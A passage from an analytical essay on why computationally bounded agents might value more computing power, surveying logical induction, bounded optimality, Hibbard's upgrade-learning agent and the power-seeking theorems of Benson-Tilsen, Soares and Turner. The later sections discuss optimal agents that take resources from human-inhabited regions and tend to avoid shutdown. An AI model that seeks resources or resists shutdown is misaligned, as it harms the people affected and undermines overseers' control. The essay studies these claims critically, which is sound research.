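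Suppose these digits are *pseudorandom* for the inductor, meaning that half of them are even in every infinite selection an efficient method could make, including a method that uses the market's own prices. Then the inductor's credence on day *n* that the *n*-th digit is even approaches 0.5.

To see why, suppose the price kept returning to 0.99. A trader could sell a share at that price, wait until somebody settled the digit, and then sell another. It would have to pay out 1 unit about half the time, so it would gain an average of 0.49 per sale, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor's price therefore can't keep returning to 0.99.

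A credence can be reasonable even when it differs greatly from the share of sentences that turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, in which the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on a single remote digit. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5, and a logical inductor learns to do so. But if one digit makes a billion sentences in a row true, the reasoner will have given each of them a credence of only 0.5.

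### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor can have credences about its own future credences. Let *Xₙ* be a quantity between 0 and 1 that mathematics determines, such as the output of a long computation, and let 𝔼ₙ be the inductor's expectation on day *n*. Let *f*(*n*) be a later day, which must be possible to compute in a time that grows no faster than some power of *f*(*n*) itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

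𝔼ₙ(*Xₙ*) ≈ 𝔼ₙ(𝔼<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(*Xₙ*)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Today's expectation is about equal to today's expectation of the later one. The inductor therefore learns not to have a low estimate of something while expecting to raise it tomorrow.

A logical inductor can still expect its credences to change. Before anyone has calculated the digit, it may be confident that its later credence in "even" will be close to either 0 or 1. If it considers the two outcomes equally likely, its expected later credence is 0.5, the same as its current credence.

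Another theorem is, roughly, that if the inductor supposes it will later be more than 95 percent confident of a sentence, its credence in the sentence on that supposition is already at least about 0.95. With a sharp threshold, this would fail for some sentences about the later credence itself, such as "my credence in this sentence on day *f*(*n*) will be below 0.5". If the later credence is at least 0.5, the sentence is false, so trusting that credence would be a mistake. The theorem avoids this problem by using a gradual threshold.

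### Why thinking longer should help

Together, these theorems about beliefs support an argument about the value of thinking. Suppose an agent faces a long series of decisions. It can make the *n*-th decision on day *n*, or wait until day *f*(*n*) and use the credences it has then. Let *U*<sub>*a*</sub> be the utility of action *a* in that decision, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. For every action *a*, today's expectation of *U*<sub>*a*</sub> is about equal to today's expectation of the later expectation. Good's proof begins with the same step, except that there the two are exactly equal.
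2. Whatever the later expectations turn out to be, the highest of them is at least as high as the one for *a*. A logical inductor learns to respect arithmetical relationships like this one.
3. Since this is true of the action that looks best today, we get

𝔼ₙ(max<sub>*b*</sub> 𝔼<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(*U*<sub>*b*</sub>)) ≳ max<sub>*a*</sub> 𝔼ₙ(*U*<sub>*a*</sub>),

where ≳ means that the left side is at least as high as the right, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.

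The left side is how good the agent expects its later choice to *look*. An overconfident agent might expect to be pleased with its later choice and still do badly, so we need one more step. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger form of the first result,

𝔼ₙ(*Xₙ* × *w*) ≈ 𝔼ₙ(𝔼<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(*Xₙ*) × *w*),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the prices on day *f*(*n*). Let *w* be the probability that the agent will take action *a* on that day. An agent that always takes the best-looking action won't do, because its probabilities jump between 0 and 1 when two actions are nearly tied. But an agent that randomizes between nearly tied actions satisfies the condition, and it can make the loss from randomizing as small as it likes. Adding up the results for all the actions shows that the expected utility of choosing later is at least about as high as that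 of choosing now.

In the digit bet, let *f*(*n*) be Ack(*n*, *n*), which leaves enough days to calculate the digit. By day *f*(*n*), the inductor's credence in "even" must be close to 0 or 1, because otherwise an efficient trader could calculate the digit and profit. The inductor learns to predict this pattern, so on day *n* it expects about 50 units from answering immediately and about 100 from answering later. Thinking therefore has a gross value of about 50 units. If waiting reduces the payoff by 5 units, the net value is about 45.

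Hacking's approach also gave 45 units, but we had to assume a credence of 0.5. Here, the credence follows from the criterion and the assumption about pi. However, the example requires waiting Ack(4, 4) days, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

The argument also assumes that the agent will act on its later credences and that its options and their payoffs don't change while it waits, apart from any stated penalty for delay. An efficient algorithm must be able to write down the whole series of decisions. The utility of each action must be a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses or believes, which rules out a bookmaker who pays according to the agent's exact credence on day *f*(*n*).

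Even when all the conditions hold, the result is weaker than Good's theorem, because on any given day a logical inductor may expect to lose slightly by thinking. This error shrinks over the series, but in a particular decision it could exceed the gain from thinking.

### What the guarantees leave out

Logical induction guarantees nothing about an agent's credences on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor. For example, we could set every credence to zero on day 23. An agent that made its only important bet that day would have no guarantee that its credences were reasonable.

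There is no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a theorem. Suppose a computable formula took any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and gave a day after which the credence would always be above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a level and a day after the formula's day on which the credence was below that level. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second does, because a logical inductor's credence in a sentence without a proof settles below 1. But no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem, so the formula can't exist.

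The algorithm also has what Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal runtime", and they don't intend it for practical use. To test one set of prices, it checks every way of labeling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 sentences, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and it may have to test a huge number of price sets before it finds a suitable one.

The agent doesn't control its own thinking, which is the most important gap for the question of whether an agent would seek computing power. The day number *n* represents both time passing and computing power increasing, and the agent can't choose to increase it. It also can't devote today's computing to the digit it is about to bet on. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm does nothing like "thinking about what to think about", which is what a metalevel decision problem describes. They suggest that a program with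 limited resources might direct its own computing with advice from a partly trained logical inductor, but they call this purely speculative.

The theory allows a rough comparison between reasoners with different amounts of computing power. If we required a market to withstand only traders whose running time grows in proportion to *n*, the resulting inductor could run faster but would miss patterns that slower traders can detect. This comparison doesn't tell us how much a given improvement in hardware would help. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks, and no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do. An agent would need such estimates to decide what to pay for a faster computer.

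### How omniscience returns in the limit

The credences that a logical inductor approaches are coherent, so an agent that had them would be logically omniscient in the sense that matters for the zero-value result. It would therefore gain nothing from extra computation.

No agent reaches that point on any particular day. For a single digit of pi, the gross value of further thought falls to zero once the inductor is nearly certain of the answer. But the agent in our series faces a new, more distant digit every day, so the value of thinking about the *n*-th digit on day *n* stays near 50 units however large *n* becomes.

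So an agent that keeps meeting harder questions can continue to benefit from thinking, even though the value of thinking about each one shrinks toward zero. I think this describes a very capable reasoner better than the idealized agent does.

### From beliefs to decisions

A decision-maker that combines a logical inductor with expected utility maximization needs credences about what would happen if it took actions that it won't in fact take. If the agent is nearly sure it will take one option, its credence that it will take the other is near zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that credences conditional on taking the other option are reasonable.

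Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take 0.5 units for certain or choose a second option. The second option pays 1 unit if the agent's program picks the certain payment in this same problem, and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows that it will take the certain payment, the second option looks better, but if it switches, it gets nothing. A logically omniscient agent that always chooses the better option would therefore contradict itself. Choosing partly at random avoids the problem, but the researchers find it implausible that rationality should require this.

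Their own theory judges actions only by the rewards the agent actually receives. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* faces one decision after another, and each time it chooses an option and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
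- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent can meet these requirements by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the winner's advice, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. To give them more chances, the agent pays every hypothesis a small allowance, for instance 1/(*n* × *i*²) units to the *i*-th hypothesis in round *n*. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the average total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

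Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a series of bets on pi. In round *t*, the agent chooses between a payment equal to pi's 2<sup>*t*</sup>-th binary digit (0 or 1) and a guaranteed payment of *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed payment and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis does better in tests than it promises, so the agent's estimate must also rise to about 0.5.

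Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn these amounts. It can do so only by taking the certain payment when that payment is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. An agent that can't predict the digit should therefore prefer a certain 0.6. By the same reasoning, in the problem that refers to the agent's own program, the agent takes the 0.5 units almost every time.

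The agent can also learn to pay for computation. Suppose that in a repeated digit bet, one option is to spend 5 units on having a reliable machine calculate the digit and then give the right answer, which guarantees 95 units. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when an efficient program can identify an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. Guessing earns only about 50 units, so the agent has to use the machine in most rounds. It only has to notice that following a hypothesis earns at least the reward the hypothesis predicts, so it can learn to use the machine without calculating the value of a computation.

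With more computing power, the agent could consider more hypotheses, some of which may find better options. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis within a given limit on running time must itself exceed that limit, though a slight excess is enough. But the agent doesn't choose the limit, which is part of its design, as it is for a logical inductor.

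The theory also evaluates each decision only by its immediate reward. Suppose the agent could spend 5 units on a machine that would calculate the digits for its next ten bets, but not for today's. The machine would raise the expected payoff of each of those ten bets from 50 units to 100, a total gain of 500. But the agent would still have to guess today's digit, so buying the machine would reduce today's expected payoff from 50 units to 45. The agent might occasionally buy the machine to test a hypothesis that recommended it, but the criterion gives it no reason to do so regularly.

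## How an agent can value computing power it does not yet have

In the original digit bet, an undecided agent gains 45 units by calculating the digit, after subtracting the cost of 5. If the cost is proportional to the time the calculation takes, a computer ten times as fast would reduce it to 0.5 units, and the agent would end up with 99.5 units instead of 95. The faster computer is therefore worth only 4.5 units to the agent, not 45, because the agent would calculate the digit even without it.

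A faster computer can also be valuable when the calculation isn't worth doing on the old one. If calculating costs 60 units on the old machine, the agent should guess and expect 50. On the new machine the cost falls to 6, so the agent can get 94 by calculating, and the machine is worth 44 units. If the old cost is 5,000 units, the new cost is still 500, so the agent should guess on either machine and the faster one is worthless. In this bet, extra speed is most valuable when calculating on the old machine is only just too expensive.

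A computer also lasts for many decisions, including ones the agent can't yet foresee. The formulas for the value of a computation take the available computations and their costs as given, so they don't measure what the agent would gain by changing either.

### Adding the computing budget to the agent's state

One remedy is to include the number of computing steps the agent has left, *B*, in the description of its situation. If *V*(*B*) is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with *B* steps left, then one more step is worth *V*(*B* + 1) − *V*(*B*).

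Suppose that in the digit bet, a rough check takes one step, is right 80 percent of the time and works only once. The exact calculation takes five steps. Steps are free, but the agent has a limited number.

| Steps available | Best plan | Expected utility | Value of one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guess | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | Rough check | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | Rough check | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | Rough check | 80 | 0 |
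| 4 | Rough check | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | Exact calculation | 100 | 0 |

An idealized agent gets 100 units in every row, so every step is worth 0 to it.

A bounded agent with one step would never buy another if it considered them one at a time, although four more are together worth 20 units. It also has to consider buying several at once. If it starts with no steps, it should buy five when each costs less than 5 units, one when each costs between 5 and 30, and none when each costs more than 30.

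We can add these purchases to the metalevel decision problem, in which the agent chooses what to compute. Let *b* be the agent's beliefs, *U*(*b*) the expected utility of acting on them now, *s*(*c*) the number of steps that computation *c* takes, and *q* the price of a step. Then

*V*(*b*, *B*) = max { *U*(*b*), max<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*b*′</sub> *P*(*b*′ | *b*, *c*) × *V*(*b*′, *B* − *s*(*c*)), *V*(*b*, *B* + 1) − *q* },

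where *c* ranges over the computations that the agent has enough steps for. The three options are to act, to compute and to buy a step.

Whether extra steps are worth buying can depend on when the agent buys them. Suppose it has one step, can buy more at 4.5 units each, and needs five for the exact calculation. Four more cost 18 units and are worth 20, so it should buy them. But if it runs the rough check first, it will use up its one step and have to buy all five for 22.5 units, which is more than they are worth.

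The gain can be much larger if the agent buys a machine instead of single steps. Suppose it faces 1,000 bets on digits and has one step of computation for each. A machine that provides five steps per bet would raise its expected total from 80,000 units to 100,000.

We can measure the value of memory in the same way. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a simple machine that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which pays 0, and a risky one, which pays 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Conditions switch with a probability of 0.001 each round. The machine doesn't see its payoffs, but each time it takes the risky action, it gets one of four signals that give partial evidence about the conditions. A machine with *N* internal states can sort what has happened so far into at most *N* categories.

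A player who always knew the conditions would average 0.5 per round. The machine averages more than 0.15 with two states and more than 0.4 with five, so even unlimited further memory would add less than 0.1. Halpern and colleagues also proved that if conditions change rarely enough, adding states brings machines of this kind as close as we like to the best possible average.

*V*(*B*) assumes that the agent would make the best use of any budget and knows how well it would do with it. In the digit bet, the agent knows that five steps are enough for a perfect answer. But an agent buying new hardware may want to run methods it has never tried.

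### Comparing the best programs for different machines

Instead of asking how an agent would use a bigger budget, we can compare whole programs. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program *bounded optimal* if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine can run. Let *L*<sub>*M*</sub> be the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) the average utility of running program *l* on *M* in a range of environments *E*. The bounded-optimal program is

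*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

A perfectly rational agent follows the best possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, even if no program could follow that rule in time. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find perfect moves, but it would lose on time in a tournament. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best average tournament result, though nobody knows which. Defining the ideal agent as the best program for its machine avoids the regress about deciding what to compute, because any time a program uses for such decisions already affects its result.

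The value of replacing machine *M* with machine *M*′ is the difference between their best programs:

max<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*′</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*′, *E*) − max<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

Russell and Subramanian work this out for programs that run one or more decision procedures from a fixed list. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the best procedure that will finish in time. In the digit bet, this gives the same results as the table.

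In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a program with no answer by then gets 0. Running only the five-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better. On a machine twice as fast, the same program is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Running only the seven-second procedure, which now takes 3.5 seconds, is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, the best possible on that machine. The faster machine adds up to 0.205, and 0.08 of that requires changing the program.

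Better programs can also be an alternative to better hardware. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that uses neural networks to read each letter's postal code before the next letter arrives. At the best arrival rate, a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same machine.

A faster machine can make up for not knowing the deadline in advance. Russell and Subramanian designed a program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If a signal announces the deadline when it arrives, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine. Doubling the speed covers deadlines that fall between two numbers in the series, and doubling it again makes up for the time spent running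 the earlier programs.

For a bet on a single digit, comparing programs gives the odd result that a bigger machine adds nothing. If the digit is even, the best program on any machine just prints "even" without calculating anything. We can avoid this by testing programs on so many digits that no program could store all the answers, or by judging programs with the credences of someone who doesn't know the digit.

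Halpern and Pass use such credences. In their theory, an agent chooses a program, which they represent as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Leaving out the program's input, the expected utility of choosing program *M* is

Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *O*(*M*, *s*), *C*(*M*, *s*)),

where *O* is the program's output in state *s* and *C* is a measure of its complexity, such as its running time. Because some of the states are mathematically impossible, the agent can be unsure about both the output and the running time. It might, for instance, have a credence of 2/3 that a program will finish within a million steps.

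Halpern and Pass define the *value of computational speedup* as the increase in the agent's best expected utility when its programs run faster by up to a given factor. The 4.5 and 44 units in the digit bet are examples.

Halpern and Pass also connected speedups to *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove that a number is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. The listener could have produced a similar conversation alone with some extra computation. They proved that if the listener already knows that the statement is true, the conversation is worth no more than a suitable speedup. This result assumes that the listener knows what every program will output and how long it will take, and never prefers to compute more.

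### Who prefers the faster machine?

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it. A bounded-optimal mail sorter sorts mail, while the post office decides whether to buy a faster one. Bounded optimality is also defined for a fixed machine, so none of the program's actions can improve the machine. Omohundro's basic model of rationally shaped systems has the same limitation.

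Automated machine learning has a similar division of labor. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes tools that search for a good learning algorithm for a dataset, typically within a time limit. The tool chooses which algorithms to try in the time it has, but a person usually decides whether to allow more time.

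Even if we let the program buy a faster machine, it could do so without estimating the machine's value, like the best starting programs in Orseau and Ring's model.

In Halpern and Pass's theory, the agent itself chooses the program, so the preference for a faster machine belongs to the agent. But the theory doesn't count the computation needed to make this choice. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies the same approach to games, assumes that agents understand the costs of each Turing machine. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating the relevant probabilities also takes computation. I think their agent is therefore more like a programmer with plenty of time than like the program. The theory suits a person choosing a laptop better than a chess robot deciding mid-game whether to rent another server.

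### Learning from past upgrades

A robot short of computing power can't simulate what it would do with a faster computer, and as Hibbard points out, its environment keeps changing while it tries.

Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes an agent that looks back at its own results instead:

1. For each past action, the agent calculates how well things went from then on.
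2. It adds these values to its record of actions and observations.
3. It looks for a program that predicts the whole record well and is also short.
4. It uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, then takes the one with the highest value.

Let *u*<sub>*j*</sub> be the utility the agent got at step *j*, and γ its discount on later utility. At step *t*, the value it calculates for the action it took at step *i* is

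(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> + γ*u*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + … + γ<sup>*t*−*i*</sup>*u*<sub>*t*</sub>) / (1 − γ<sup>*t*−*i*+1</sup>).

The division makes short and long stretches of the record comparable.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent gets 0.2 units of utility per step until it upgrades its processor and 0.4 per step from then on. In a long record, the upgrade is worth 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, while actions taken long before it are worth about 2. If the agent can upgrade again, it has some reason to expect another improvement.

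The agent must still work out which action caused the upgrade. Whatever it did just before the upgrade has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, even if that action contributed nothing. A record with several upgrades at different times would help to separate the actions that cause upgrades from those that only happen to come before them.

With this approach, the agent can value a better processor without knowing what it would think with one. In an exchange with Hibbard (2015), Benja Fallenstein gave the example of an agent whose average score rises significantly every time it upgrades its hardware. Even a model far too small to simulate the real world might learn this pattern and predict a higher score after the next upgrade.

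Chess programs provide some evidence that such patterns exist. Hibbard cites a 2013 study by Ferreira, who found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. A designer can use this relationship to predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

A chess robot could use a similar relationship to value faster hardware. Suppose it has learned that searching one move deeper adds 50 rating points and takes three times as much computing. A machine nine times as fast would let it search two moves deeper and gain 100 points. By the usual Elo formula, this would raise its average score against an equal opponent from 50 to 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Against opponents rated 400 points below it, its score would rise only from about 91 to 95 percent. The robot can compare these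 gains with the price of the machine without knowing which moves the deeper search would find.

But the robot has to have seen its results vary with its resources, or have learned about this from other programs. It also has to assume that the pattern will continue, and a relationship that holds for small upgrades might fail for a machine a million times as fast. For Hibbard's agent, finding the best model of its record would also take far more computation than any real machine could do. It has to use an approximation, which could be wrong about the value of hardware too.

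### When an opponent has more computing power

In competition, the value of more computing power also depends on how much the opponent has. Hibbard studied this with *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. A player with enough computing power to predict the other's choices can win every time.

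In the experiments in Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, each player predicted its opponent using a table of past games, whose length represented the player's computing resources. Both tables started at the same length, but a player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the resources and the other never recovered.

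When the players made random choices more often, the contest became stable. A player that chooses heads or tails with equal probability wins half its games on average, however powerful its opponent. A weak player in this game can therefore protect itself without more computing power, although it gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Hibbard later gave his self-modeling agent the option of choosing at random, so it could learn when being unpredictable helps.

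Hibbard's experiments show that an early advantage can grow when winning brings more computing power. They don't show that agents would try to get more computing power, because the rules gave the winner a longer table automatically and neither player could choose to get one.

### What an agent needs in order to seek computing power

An agent that chooses actions by predicting their results will seek computing power for thinking only if its model represents that its computational limits make its results worse, and only if it has an action that would relax those limits.

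The agent with one step in the digit bet shows why both conditions are necessary. If nobody sells steps, it may know that four more would be worth 20 units but be unable to get them. If steps are for sale but the agent wrongly believes that its rough check is always right, it will see no reason to buy any. AIXItl, with its fixed limits, meets neither condition.

The model can be crude, because Hibbard's agent needs only a learned connection between upgrades and better results, not a theory of its own thinking. The model can also be wrong. If the agent overestimates the benefit of faster hardware, it may buy machines that don't improve its decisions.

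Programs that don't choose by prediction are an exception. A programmer can write a web server that rents a second machine whenever traffic is heavy, and the server doesn't need to represent its own limits or estimate what the machine is worth.

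## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they leave out

A *power-seeking theorem* is a mathematical result that agents with many different goals tend to gain resources or keep their options open. Such theorems turn the informal arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom into proofs about simple models. But none of the main theorems covers an agent that both represents its computational limits and can relax them, so we can learn a good deal from them about why agents would seek energy and matter or avoid shutdown, but not about why an agent would want a computer to think with.

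### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into *n* regions. At each step the agent takes an action in every region, which changes that region's state according to a fixed rule. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources in a region determine which actions are possible there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, technologies, and whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

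A strategy is *feasible* if the agent always has the resources its actions require. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares define the agent *A* as the feasible strategy with the highest utility:

*A* = argmax<sub>strategy ∈ Feasible</sub> *U*(strategy).

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's state makes no difference to its utility. Three theorems suggest that indifference won't necessarily make the agent leave the region alone. They rely on a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that gains resources there without losing any, though it may need to borrow resources from the agent's pool.

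- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and there is a cheap lunch in *i* that needs only resources an optimal strategy isn't using elsewhere. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from *i*.
- **Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without resources from *i*. If a cheap lunch in *i* would pay for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, then *every* optimal strategy takes resources from *i*.
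- **Theorem 3.** This is still true of an agent that cares about region *i*, as long as the strategy elsewhere is worth more than *u* + Δ*u*, where Δ*u* is the largest difference that the state of *i* can make to the agent's utility.

In the proof of Theorem 2, a strategy that takes nothing from region *i* can get at most *u* from the other regions, so a strategy that adds the cheap lunch and uses the resources gained does better.

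The "Bit Universe" is an example. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently but yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose region *h* contains a 1 and a 0, and the agent doesn't care about either. The only other region contains two 0s, each worth 1 unit of utility if flipped. If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to burn one of these 0s to flip the other, so *u* is 1. If it burns both bits in *h*, it can flip both 0s and get 2. By Theorem 2, every optimal strategy burns something in *h*.

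Now suppose the agent values each 1 in *h* at 0.4 units. The state of *h* can then make a difference of at most 0.8. Since 2 is more than 1.8, Theorem 3 applies and the agent still burns bits in *h*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of *h* as the region where humans live. In MIRI's summary, highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, if the resources are useful enough to justify the effort.

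A computer can be a resource in this model if it makes new actions possible, such as steering a thousand robots at once. But it can't help the agent choose, because *A* is by definition the best feasible strategy, and finding it takes no resources. In the digit bet, the rule for the bookmaker's region already determines which answer wins, so *A* includes that answer. The agent wouldn't pay for a barometer either, because the model contains no uncertainty.

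A real agent can say "even" without knowing the digit, and it will be right about half the time. We could force calculation into the model by replacing the actions "say even" and "say odd" with "give the right answer", which requires a resource called "the digit". If a free calculation produced this resource, Theorem 2 would show that every optimal strategy calculates. But the model would then treat an agent that doesn't know the answer as if it were unable to say it.

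Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a different way "to model 'computational resources.'" The agent's actions would normally have effects only once every hundred turns, but certain resources would let it act more often. Over 1,000 turns, an agent that went from acting every hundred turns to acting every ten would get 100 effective actions instead of 10. The agent would already choose the best possible action each time, so the added computation would let it act more often without improving its choices.

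They themselves call such devices "somewhat ad hoc." They leave the desire for computing power to a future model of bounded agents, along with the desires to learn hard logical truths and to become more rational.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an agent that moves between the states of a Markov decision process and receives a reward in each state. They treat the reward function *R* as the agent's goal. Instead of using a list of resources, they measure how useful a state is by averaging over many possible goals.

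Let *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) be the most reward the agent can expect from state *s* onward, where γ is its discount on later rewards. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × 𝔼<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

The expectation averages over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

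Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The highest of *k* such numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1). A state the agent can never leave therefore has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the other state but must return at once, the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

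The theorems themselves count goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the argument with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
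|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Whenever death is best, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Goals that favor going right therefore outnumber the others by two to one, whichever three different numbers are used as utilities.

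Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if the options after one action include a relabeled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. They conclude that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state they can't leave.

The optimal action doesn't always lead to the most POWER. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues compare an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 with one that leads to 2/3. When rewards are random, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal two thirds of the time, because seeking POWER there is usually a detour. They also acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* cautions that results that rely on substantial assumptions about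 goals or environments give only limited support to Bostrom's claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges the inference from power being useful to agents pursuing it.

The part of the definition that matters here is *V*\*, the value of the *best* policy. Consider a digit bet that ends in one of two permanent states, "paid" and "unpaid". The agent can reach either state by answering immediately, since one answer wins and the other loses. If it calculates first, it can still reach the same two states. For an agent that cares mostly about the long run, POWER is about 2/3 in both cases, so calculating first adds no POWER. The best policy for getting paid already includes the right answer, so POWER assumes that the agent knows how to use every option it has.

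Turner and colleagues noticed that defining POWER by the best policy can give strange results. Some policy would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they define a version of POWER for bounded agents, which replaces the best policy with the one the agent would actually come up with for each goal.

In one example, an agent chooses between two rooms. The first leads to two endings, both easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of these each require a single correct action out of 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup>, and almost every other action leads to the third. With random rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. An agent that will never find the hidden actions has 2/3 in the first room and only 1/2 in the second, so it should prefer the first.

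This version can assign a value to thinking. Suppose an agent in the digit bet guesses at random if it hasn't calculated, but can bring about whichever result it wants once it has. Its bounded POWER is 1/2 before the calculation and 2/3 after. The values differ because the description of the state includes whether the agent has calculated, and the quality of its choices depends on that.

Turner and colleagues write that bounded agents gain power partly by improving their policies. In their example, the agent gets better policies by learning how the environment works and solving it, and they compare its POWER before and after. The example has no action that gives the agent a better way of choosing policies. Their theorems about what most goals favor also concern optimal policies, while a bounded agent follows an imperfect one. Even if calculating raises the agent's bounded POWER, it won't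 calculate unless its policy happens to include that action.

Turner later became much more critical of the optimality results, though for a different reason. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about them, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward functions. Rewards shape an agent during training, but the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. Turner recommended the follow-up work with Tadepalli as more realistic about reward and less dependent on optimal policies.

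### Decision-makers that don't optimize

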